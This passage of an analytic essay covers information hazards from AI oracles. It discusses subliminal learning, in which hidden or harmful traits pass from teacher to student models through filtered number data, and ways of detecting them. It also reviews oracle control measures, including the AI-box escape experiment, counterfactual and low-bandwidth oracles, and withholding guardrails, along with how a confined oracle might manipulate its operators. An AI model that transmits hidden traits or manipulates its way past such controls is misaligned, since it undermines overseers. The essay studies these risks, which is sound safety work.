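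A filter that checks answers one at a time can do almost nothing about this hazard, which comes from the collection of answers as a whole. The hazard also depends on whether the reader trains models, and it grows as the answers get better. A filter could remove the reasoning and release only the conclusions, but the answers would then be less informative as well as less useful for training.

### Traits that pass through numbers

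A student can also pick up traits that no reader would find in the training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. They filter its answers. In the version that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe, the filter discards any answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
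4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on what is left. This copy is the student, and the researchers ask it for its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% (Hughes, 2026, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*). Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (MeteoWeb, 2026) reports that students of badly behaved teachers called for violence or crime, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

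A toy example shows how a student model can acquire a preference for owls by imitating a teacher's numbers. Suppose each model has two weights, p and q, which both start at 0. A model's output on a number prompt is p + q/2, and its preference for owls is p + q. Acquiring the preference moves both of the teacher's weights to 1. The teacher then outputs 1.5 on the number prompt, while the student still outputs 0.

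The student takes one training step of size 0.1 to reduce this gap. Each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the output, so p rises by 0.1 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.15 and q by 0.1 × 1.5 × ½ = 0.075. The student's liking for owls rises from 0 to 0.225, although it has trained only on numbers.

A student with a different base may connect its weights to owls differently. If its liking for owls is p − 2q, the same step changes that liking by 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.

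Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model has the same base as its teacher, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher's weights, whatever the output is about, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate the result in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism in real language models. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns nearly the same shift. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the learned preference. Different models represent the same animal by different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes from one model to another.

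### How much does a shared base matter?

Early experiments suggested that the teacher and the student had to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
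|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A trait can therefore pass between models that don't share a base, but the effect is usually far weaker. It may pass more easily when the training text is richer than lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects, as questions put to an oracle would.

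Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out. The effect also vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with such add-ons. But Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it is not purely a by-product of LoRA. It is less clear whether the effect would be strong in a large model trained that way.

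The trait can have effects outside text. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used such a student to interpret the prompts for an image generator, which then drew the student's favourite animal more often.

The developer of an oracle is most at risk from this, because its own models are the most likely to share the oracle's base. The oracle's assumed truthfulness gives only partial protection, since a truthful oracle might still be quite indifferent to what people do with its answers. That indifference does limited harm in a system that only answers questions and has a filter in front of it, but it could do much more in a student that also runs programs.

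### Is this a template hazard?

Subliminal learning fits Bostrom's description well in some ways. A student model acquires a trait that nobody asked it to copy, much as a person can emulate a role model without noticing.

The resemblance is also weaker because a child who copies a delinquent friend has seen him misbehave, whereas the student model gets only numbers from its teacher. It's hard to say what true information about owls those numbers contain. At most they are evidence about the teacher, which would make this closer to a signalling hazard.

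Imitation may not be essential. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) used lists of random numbers that no teacher had written. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards naming a certain animal, and left some of the others out of its training. This changed which animal the model named as its favourite. Their note is preliminary, and they are unsure why the method works, but it suggests that suitable numbers don't have to come from a teacher with the trait.

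Subliminal learning of a harmful trait is plainly an information system hazard, which is the term in Bostrom's second division for a risk that some input will adversely affect the behaviour of a non-human information system. The term describes the effect and leaves open how the information got there. Template is the nearest of Bostrom's six modes, but it fits only loosely. Copying an oracle's visible skills by distillation is much closer to his examples of template hazards.

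### Looking for the trait in the student

Filtering answers does not stop a hidden trait from getting through. The filter in the number experiments was already about as strict as a filter can be, since it allowed only digits and separators.

Part of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to each other. In Pythia models, between 40% and 92% of the effect survived. A filter that examined thousands of answers together could in principle detect odd frequencies and even them out. But in OLMo models only 5% to 36% of the effect survived, so most of the signal in those models came from something other than the frequencies.

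Whoever builds a filter would also have to know which model was going to train on the answers. Long and Paulo found that the numbers that worked best varied between models, even when the models differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. The same list could therefore be harmless to one model and change another. Removing the signal is no easier, because although a filter can replace arbitrary numbers without loss, changing the thickness of the lock maker's spring would make the answer wrong.

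Egan and colleagues search the student's weights instead. They have one teacher write a set of training data for each of several tasks, then they train a separate copy of the same base model on each set. A task such as coding changes some copies a lot and others hardly at all, while the hidden trait should change all of them by about the same amount. The method therefore looks for a change that is consistent across the copies, even if it is small.

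Suppose the trait moves four copies by 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 in one direction, and coding skill moves them by 0, 0, 10 and 10 in another. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for coding, so coding would rank first on averages alone. The variances are 0.01 and 25. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.2 for coding, so the trait now ranks far above coding. The full method does the same for many directions at once.

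The researchers can then amplify the change to find out what it is. In their tests, the amplified model began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions. Removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill at the tasks. The method did not require them to specify the animal in advance.

These tests covered animal preferences in one fairly small model. The method always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, so someone still has to interpret the result. It also requires the student's weights and several sets of data from the same teacher. A developer that trains its next model on its oracle's answers has both, but it can't examine a model that a stranger has trained on the published answers.

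## What do the wording of an answer and the fact that it was given convey?

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 in 100 die. Both statements give the same true fact, but the second will frighten more patients. This is an evocation hazard, because the extra fear comes from the wording alone. A patient who hears only that the surgeon wants to see him today may also be frightened. This is a signalling hazard, because he draws a conclusion from the request itself. A filter can do a lot about wording but very little about signalling, because people can draw conclusions from the fact that an answer was given, even if they never read it.

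### Two true descriptions of one choice

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another of 155 in terms of deaths.

| Group | Certain option | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
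|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Both groups had the same choice, since 400 of the 600 people die if 200 live. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Saving 600 people feels better than saving 200, but not three times as good. Suppose saving n lives has a felt value of √n, and n deaths feel bad by the same amount. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2, so people take the certain option. If they think about deaths instead, the badness is 20 for 400 certain deaths and 16.3 for a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths, so they gamble.

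The effect is real but probably smaller than the first experiment suggested. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 6,271 people in 36 samples (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). They measured a standardized effect size of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. An effect of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of a little under 30 percentage points between the two groups, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had found a gap of 50. The effect was about as large in other countries as in the United States.

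The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the effect comes from imprecise language, since a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persists when the wording is precise.

Changing a single verb in a question can affect people's answers as much as describing outcomes in terms of deaths instead of lives. In a 1941 survey, 62% of Americans who were asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy said it should not, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid such speeches said it should. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect when they repeated this comparison.

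A truthful oracle could use either description of the disease programmes, and its choice could affect how many people die. If the gamble had a 40% chance of saving everyone, it would save 240 people on average, 40 more than the certain option. If the shares in the table stayed the same, half of all decision-makers would choose the gamble when they read about deaths but not when they read about lives saved. Describing the programmes in terms of lives saved would then lead to an average of 0.5 × 40 = 20 more deaths per outbreak. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians as among students.

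### Suicide reports

The most serious evidence about harmful presentation comes from research on media reports of suicide. Researchers call a rise in suicides after such reports the Werther effect. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority point to a causal link between the reports and later suicides. True stories about celebrity suicides had the most influence. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012) also found an association in most of the 56 articles it reviewed, but warned of reporting bias, which can make a link look stronger than it is.

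In a 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. These findings don't show that the wording of the reports causes the harm. The first figure depends on who died and the second on a specific detail, so a dry report that kept both facts might do nearly as much harm. Bostrom lists copycat suicides under bad role models, which makes them closer to a template hazard than to evocation.

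Guidelines for journalists work like a filter, since editors apply them before the public sees a report. In 1987, newspapers in Vienna adopted such guidelines for reporting suicides on the city's underground railway. Elmar Etzersdorfer and Gernot Sonneck reported that suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% within half a year. But the newspapers printed fewer and shorter reports as well as less dramatic ones, so nobody can say how much the calmer language contributed.

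To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to give two groups the same facts in different words and then count deaths, which no ethics committee is likely to allow. The existing evidence therefore supports leaving out details, or printing fewer reports, more strongly than it supports dry prose. Editors are still right to use dry prose, because they lose almost nothing by it.

### Facts and style in AI persuasion

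Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can measure opinions before and after a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss British politics with almost 77,000 people. They told each model to argue for a position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. They then measured how far people's agreement with the position differed, on a 100-point scale, from that of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

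Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points. Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy, including storytelling. Two methods that psychologists have recommended, appealing to the listener's own moral values and the patient questioning that campaigners call deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

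Many of these claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from falsehood, because a model told to make information up became no more persuasive. An oracle limited to true statements would therefore probably keep most of this persuasive power, as long as enough true facts supported its position.

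Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so a confident tone can't explain its advantage. The human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

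In one version of the experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the message length and writing speed of a debater. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This is strong evidence that style was not the main cause, but it is not conclusive because the restriction changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims. People also felt less understood by the restricted AI, although their ratings of its arguments fell nearly twice as much.

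These results are compatible with the framing experiments, in which different wordings of the same facts changed many people's choices. The disease problem has only a few facts and two options that are equally good on average, so a small change in wording can change the choice. In a 14-minute conversation, the AI can introduce dozens of new facts, and their number matters more than their style. A filter that rewrote the AI's side of the conversation in dry prose would probably leave most of the AI's influence in place.

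It isn't clear that a filter should try to remove this influence, since someone who changes his mind because of relevant true facts has usually learned something. But Bostrom remarks that gullible people often have reason to avoid highly persuasive people, and the volume of facts may overwhelm a reader who can't tell which matter. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers surveyed again, a median of ten months later.

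### What a filter can rewrite

A filter is most likely to work against an evocation hazard when the harm comes from a physical feature of the presentation. Bostrom recounts that in 1997 an episode of a Japanese cartoon showed an explosion with flashing lights, and ambulances took 685 children to hospital. Flicker can cause seizures in people with a particular form of epilepsy, though some of the viewers may have been suffering from mass hysteria. If an oracle answered with a video, a program could measure the flicker without knowing who was watching. It could then slow the flicker down without changing the story, so this hazard passes all three tests for a filter.

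Vivid prose is almost as easy to deal with. A language model could reduce the burglary scene in the lock maker's answer to one plain sentence, and the directors would still have the fact they need.

The second test is harder to meet, because different things upset or tempt different readers. A rich description of a wine may harm a recovering alcoholic and please everyone else. But a filter that can rewrite answers doesn't have to find the dangerous passages, because it can put every answer in dry prose. Rewriting 9,999 harmless answers this way does much less harm than blocking them, because the askers still get the facts and most of them lose very little.

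Some readers need vivid wording. A town that asks the oracle for a flood warning wants people to leave their homes, and a paragraph about water levels may not persuade them to. A novelist who asks for a frightening scene can't use a dry one. Removing the evocation from these answers would remove what the asker wanted, so the hazard fails the third test.

Other answers cause pain however they are worded. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter arrives after her death, she dies in peace. A kindly worded letter may hurt her less than a blunt one, but any letter that truthfully gives the news will cause her grief. A filter could prevent this grief only by withholding the letter, and she might have wanted to know, if only to change her will.

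### Is any wording neutral?

Dry prose can still sway a reader. If 600 people are at risk, "400 people will die" and "200 people will be saved" describe the same outcome in equally dry language, so a filter for vivid language would pass both.

Arguably, no wording is neutral. An oracle that explains how a lock works can't describe every scratch on every part, so it has to choose what to mention and simplify the rest. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom make this point in *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper on oracles, and ask for "informative accuracy" rather than strict truth. For most cooks, "Water boils at 100 degrees" is a better answer than a page about air pressure, even though it is not strictly true on a mountain.

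If 20 facts bear on a question and the answer has space for five, an oracle can choose which five to mention in 15,504 ways. A truthful oracle will not use the misleading selections, but many fair ones remain, and they may lead the same reader to different decisions. There are also several fair ways to describe a single fact. Tversky and Kahneman mention a study of a hypothetical vaccine that lowered the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when told it worked in half of all cases than when told it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains.

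The reply is that a filter doesn't need a neutral wording in order to avoid harmful ones. Tversky and Kahneman provide good evidence for this, although they were not writing about filters. They asked 150 people to make two choices:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the certain gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% took the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750 and is therefore $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers offered the combined totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. Presenting the totals is plainly better than presenting the choices separately, though neither presentation is neutral.

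A filter could apply the same idea by requiring an answer to give both counts, 200 survivors and 400 deaths. It could also follow a convention its operators fixed in advance, such as always stating deaths first. The convention might be slanted itself, but nobody could adjust it to suit a particular question, which would matter if an oracle chose its words to serve its own goals. For important decisions, the operators could write two truthful versions of an answer and show each to a different group of test readers. If the groups chose differently, the real reader should see both versions.

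This reply seems right for crude cases such as the two disease descriptions. It is weaker when someone has to decide which wording is harmful. In the original problem both programmes save 200 people on average, so a filter can't classify either description as harmful just because it leads people to choose one programme over the other. The filter can show that the choice depends on the wording, but not which choice is better. The selection of facts is even harder to check, because a filter can compare two wordings of a fact in the answer but may be unable to detect which facts the oracle left out.

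### What an answer reveals about its sender

People often learn as much from what someone chooses to mention, or from the fact that they speak at all, as from what they say. Bostrom's father once missed an important football match because of work and avoided the news so that he could watch the repeat. Bostrom's grandfather, who had watched the match live, could not help alluding to it, and although he never stated the result, the father could guess who had won.

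An oracle's answer can reveal that its owner has an oracle, even to people who never read the answer. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain company has one. The company then releases a battery that it would have had a 50% chance of inventing with an oracle and a 1% chance without. The probability that the company has an oracle and invents the battery is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the probability that it has no oracle and invents the battery is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The rival should therefore raise its estimate that the company has an oracle to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%.

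The answer also shows that the oracle is at least capable enough to solve the problem. Readers of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts could conclude, without following any of the proofs, that the company had an unreleased model able to write them. OpenAI wanted people to know this, but another owner might not want to reveal what its oracle can do.

A government that learns of a rival's oracle might hurry to build its own, perhaps with less care. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik 1 embarrassed the United States, and Bostrom describes the Apollo programme as a direct response. He also describes cases in which knowledge made people targets. In 1932 Stalin's wife was found dead, apparently by suicide, and the authorities blamed appendicitis. Two doctors who refused to sign the false certificate were later executed after a trial supposedly about something else. Anyone known to have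 access to an oracle might likewise attract thieves, spies or a suspicious government.

An answer can also reveal what the questioner worries about. Suppose a finance ministry asks whether a certain bank could survive if its customers withdrew 20% of their deposits at once, and the oracle truthfully says yes. If the customers hear that the ministry asked, some of them will wonder why and take out their money. Withdrawals might reach 30%, and the bank might fail. A refusal can send a similar signal, because it shows that the filter's owner considers the subject dangerous.

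### Why editing leaves the signal in place

The text of an answer contains some information about its sender. A filter can delete the oracle's name, the repeated question and any phrasing that identifies the author. Klein and colleagues attributed a quotation to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden, and people agreed with it more when they thought it was Washington's. Filtering has some value because an oracle's name could have a similar effect on any sentence. But deleting the name also removes a good reason to trust a correct answer.

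Deleting the author's name from a text conceals the author only if somebody else could have written it. If 20 organisations are equally likely to have written it, a reader can give each of them only a 5% chance. The worst case for anonymity is an oracle far ahead of every other system, because its best answers have only one plausible source.

In the bank example, the ministry's answer was true, dry and reassuring, but the customers never saw it. They reacted to the news that someone had asked, so no edit to the answer would help. A signalling hazard of this kind fails the first of the three tests because the text does not cause the harm.

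The remedy is to control who learns that the question was asked and answered. The ministry can limit the answer to three officials and ask them to keep it secret. It can also ask about all 40 of the country's banks every month, whether or not it is worried, so that customers learn nothing from hearing that it asked about their bank. The oracle would have to answer 39 more questions each month, but this is a small burden compared with a bank failure.

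Secrecy is harder to keep once the owner acts on an answer. During the Second World War the British could read many German messages in the Enigma cipher. Before attacking a convoy they had found this way, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft for the crew to see, so that the Germans would blame the aircraft and not suspect the cipher. The Germans never saw the decoded messages, so editing them would have made no difference, but the attack itself could reveal that the British had read them. An oracle's owner might need similar tricks, and would then be deceiving people even though the oracle was not.

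Limiting who learns of an oracle's answers can make people more willing to ask it sensitive questions. Bostrom cites a study which found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less dissent after the committee began to publish detailed transcripts of its meetings. If every question to an oracle became public, officials might similarly stop asking about the banks that worried them most. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out what an oracle's owner is using it for.

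The lock maker can keep its question secret only for a while. Three engineers may be enough to repair the design, but to fix the locks already in use, the maker has to tell its customers to bring them in. Burglars will then learn that the old locks have a fault worth finding, however blandly the maker words the notice.

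## Do narrower questions or shorter answers work better than a filter?

An oracle's operators could restrict what people ask or how long the answers can be, instead of filtering the answers. If nobody asks which fault in a lock is easiest to exploit, a filter has no ranking of faults to block, and an oracle that can only answer yes or no can't give anyone a blueprint.

Researchers have proposed many such restrictions, but mostly because they worried that an oracle with aims of its own might talk people into releasing it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and tried to persuade other people to let him out, although each would earn $10 for refusing. He succeeded in three of five attempts. The paper briefly acknowledges that an oracle's answers might be dangerous in themselves, but it is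 mainly about preventing escape. A restriction that prevents escape may do little to keep dangerous information out of the oracle's answers.

### Choosing what to ask

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest choosing the questions in advance. The operators could publish a list and ask only questions that win nine-tenths of the vote.

A public vote on which questions to ask the oracle would stop most requests for plainly dangerous data, since few voters would approve a request for a nerve gas recipe. It would work less well against dangerous ideas, because voters see only the question. Someone who votes on "Why do some wheat plants survive this fungus?" can't tell whether the answer will suggest a new way to destroy wheat. Publishing the list of questions also creates attention and signalling hazards before the oracle has answered anything, because people who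 want to do harm can read the list too.

The vote would also block many useful questions. A question needs 90 of 100 votes, so any 11 voters can reject it. If each voter independently has a 90% chance of approving a question, it passes only about 58% of the time. If the chance is 80%, it passes less than 1% of the time.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed asking a confined AI only safe questions, meaning ones that people could have answered without a superintelligence. This would exclude designs that no human could have produced, which a filter is especially bad at judging. But a thief could work through 1,000 published weaknesses by himself, so asking for the best one counts as a safe question, and the answer could save him hundreds of trials. The restriction also rules out answers that only an oracle could find, which are a large part of the reason to build one.

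Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also consider confining an oracle to a narrow domain. An oracle that only answers questions about locks will not help anyone make a virus, but every type of hazard remains within its domain. The drug company's program that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules was very narrow. A narrow oracle is also less useful for problems that cross fields, such as a lock that jams because its steel corrodes in sea air.

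Restricting what an oracle talks about is easier than restricting what it knows. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* casts doubt on limiting the information an oracle receives, because a superintelligent system could deduce a great deal from any question people ask it.

### Asking for predictions instead of plans

The 2012 paper recommends questions about what will happen over questions that begin with "how can we". The answer to "How can we stop thieves from opening this lock?" is a plan, which may include a principle, a method or measurements that a thief could use, while the answer to "How many of these locks will thieves open next year?" is a number. Asking for predictions therefore reduces data, idea and template hazards. It reduces attention hazards less, since a forecast of 5,000 burglaries would show thieves that the lock is worth studying.

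The lock maker needs a repair as well as a forecast. It could design several repairs itself and ask the oracle how many burglaries to expect with each, but a thief could also describe several tools and ask how often each would work.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If the oracle announces that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. An oracle whose only goal was accuracy might prefer such self-fulfilling predictions.

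### An oracle rewarded only for unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the counterfactual oracle, a design that removes this motive. The paper assumes that the oracle tries to maximize its reward, a score that its designers control.

Suppose the operators want to know how many burglaries a town will have next month. The procedure has four steps:

1. The oracle writes down a number, o.
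2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer permanently. Suppose it does so 1% of the time.
3. If the device does not hide the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits until the end of the month, records the number of burglaries, F, and gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)².

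The whole rule is

R = −I × (F − o)²

where I is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the oracle assigns equal probability to 10 and 20 burglaries if nobody reads its answer. If it writes 15, it will be wrong by 5 either way, so its average reward when the answer is hidden is −25. If it writes 10 or 20, it will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 10 the other half, so its average reward is −50. The best answer is therefore 15, the expected number of burglaries if nobody reads the answer.

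If the oracle chose a number to frighten or please its readers, it would get a lower reward when the answer is hidden and no benefit when people read it, because the reward is then zero whatever they do. The oracle therefore has no motive to manipulate its readers, provided that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate the automatic system.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the rule on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. They assumed that if people read a prediction, the company's profit would be 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If people read a prediction of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company would earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read.

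If the network had instead been trained to be accurate when people read its predictions, it could have predicted 10.5 for this company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Readers of a counterfactual oracle's answer therefore have to treat it as a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it, which may differ from what will actually happen.

This design does almost nothing about information hazards. If someone asks how poisonous a new compound is, the most accurate answer earns the highest reward, and an attacker who reads it learns the truth. The design doesn't limit length either, since the operators can ask many questions at once and add up the rewards. It does reduce the evocation hazards that an oracle creates on purpose by choosing words for their effect on the reader, but an oracle that is already truthful and indifferent to what people do would have no reason to create them.

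The design's main drawback is that operators can ask only questions whose outcomes someone will eventually measure. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Operators who were unwilling to test a poison would therefore have trouble asking about it, which offers a little accidental protection. The lock maker would have trouble too, because an explanation of why its lock fails can't be checked against a simple measurement. The operators would also lose one answer in 100, and they couldn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

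### How much fits into a short answer?

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a fixed list of answers. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest message that could get the oracle released, and allow only shorter messages. The 2012 paper suggests the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, this restriction would considerably slow down an oracle that wanted to manipulate people, but the oracle could still push human development in particular directions through its answers.

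A length limit has a great advantage over a filter because nobody has to recognise the danger. A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain a new protein sequence, whether the protein dissolves blood clots or kills people. The limit therefore works even if the oracle is far more capable than its operators.

We can compare different kinds of answers by measuring them in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit when yes and no are equally likely, and a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before it.

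| Answer | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 |
| One of 1,000 options | 10 |
| A probability to three decimal places | 10 |
| A six-digit code for a safe | 20 |
| "The latch and the bolt share one spring" | 40 |
| An English sentence of 100 letters | 100 |
| 100 letters of DNA | 200 |
| A protein of 300 amino acids | 1,300 |
| A 10-kilobyte drawing | 80,000 |

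Limiting answers to 20 bits would stop almost every data hazard, although the code for the safe would just fit. It would also stop written-out methods, which are template hazards, and vivid descriptions, which are evocation hazards. A short answer can still be upsetting, such as "no" to a mother who asks whether her son is alive.

The limit would also stop most ideas, though fewer than the table suggests, because an idea takes far fewer bits to convey when the reader already has a list that contains it. The sentence about the shared spring takes about 40 bits in English. But if the lock has 60 parts, there are only 1,770 pairs of parts, and the oracle could tell a locksmith which pair to examine in 11 bits. Proof that something is possible takes only one bit.

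Attention hazards easily fit within a length limit because a short answer is enough to point to something. Suppose an adversary wants the best of 1,024 options and would otherwise try them in random order. He needs 512.5 trials on average. If the oracle tells him which half of the list contains the best option, the average falls to 256.5, so one bit saves him 256 trials. The second bit saves another 128, but the tenth saves only half a trial. A one-bit answer therefore gives him about half the benefit of a ten-bit answer.

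Signalling hazards may need no answer at all, as when customers hear that a finance ministry has asked about their bank.

Several short answers can together convey more than the limit on each one allows. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The operators might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle chooses among 32 possibilities, so together they can select any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, including a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend splitting up a question only if people can check each part before they ask for the next. Information hazards can build up even if the oracles are honest, since someone could collect an 80,000-bit drawing by asking 16,000 questions with 5-bit answers.

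A short limit on answers reduces an oracle's usefulness less when people can list the possible answers themselves. A hospital that wants to know which of 1,000 existing drugs to test first can get its full answer in 10 bits. The lock maker can learn which part is at fault, and if its engineers list 1,000 possible repairs, the oracle can choose the best one. But within that limit, the oracle can't propose a repair that nobody has listed or explain why one works.

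It can also be hard to reward such an oracle for a good choice. If it picks one research project from a list, its operators won't know how well the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. This seems reasonable for small projects but would be expensive for large ones. They also warn against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because people always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers. "Which of our 40 banks will fail first?" might be such a question, even though the answer takes less than 6 bits.

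### Letting the oracle withhold answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest asking the oracle to withhold answers that would be too disruptive. This would solve the biggest problem with a human filter, which is that the human is less capable than the oracle. The oracle could also consider how people would react to the news that it had answered, so in principle it could prevent hazards of every type.

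Specifying what counts as disruptive is difficult. A very cheap battery might ruin several oil-producing countries and still be a good thing. An oracle that withheld every answer with large effects would withhold many of the most valuable ones. An asker who got no answer might also infer that he had found something important.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact rule. Its proposed system predicts how likely statements are to be true, and a guardrail uses the same predictor to decide whether to release each prediction. The designers specify a harmful event, and the guardrail estimates the probability of that event if the system releases the prediction and if it withholds it. The guardrail converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds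 by at least a fixed threshold.

Suppose the harmful event is more than 1,000 burglaries through one model of lock in a year. The guardrail estimates a 10% chance of this if the system withholds its answer about the lock and a 30% chance if the system releases the answer. The log-odds are −2.20 and −0.85, so releasing the answer raises them by 1.35. If the threshold is 1, the system withholds the answer. If only the maker will see the answer and can repair the locks in time, releasing it might instead lower the chance to 5%. The rule counts any decrease as zero, so the system releases the answer.

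This could be much better than a filter that looks only at the text, because the estimate can account for who will read the answer and what they will do. It could catch a hazard that no human reviewer would recognise. But it works only as well as its predictions, and someone has to name the harm in advance. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the right harm a very difficult question and do not try to settle it.

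The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. The same paper says that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. The lock maker's question is such a case, because without an answer the faulty locks stay on people's doors. Another problem is that the rule measures proportional changes. Raising the chance of harm from one in a million to three in a million increases the log-odds by about 1.1, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer. That may be right for a pandemic but would be far too strict for a burglary.

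### Scientist AI

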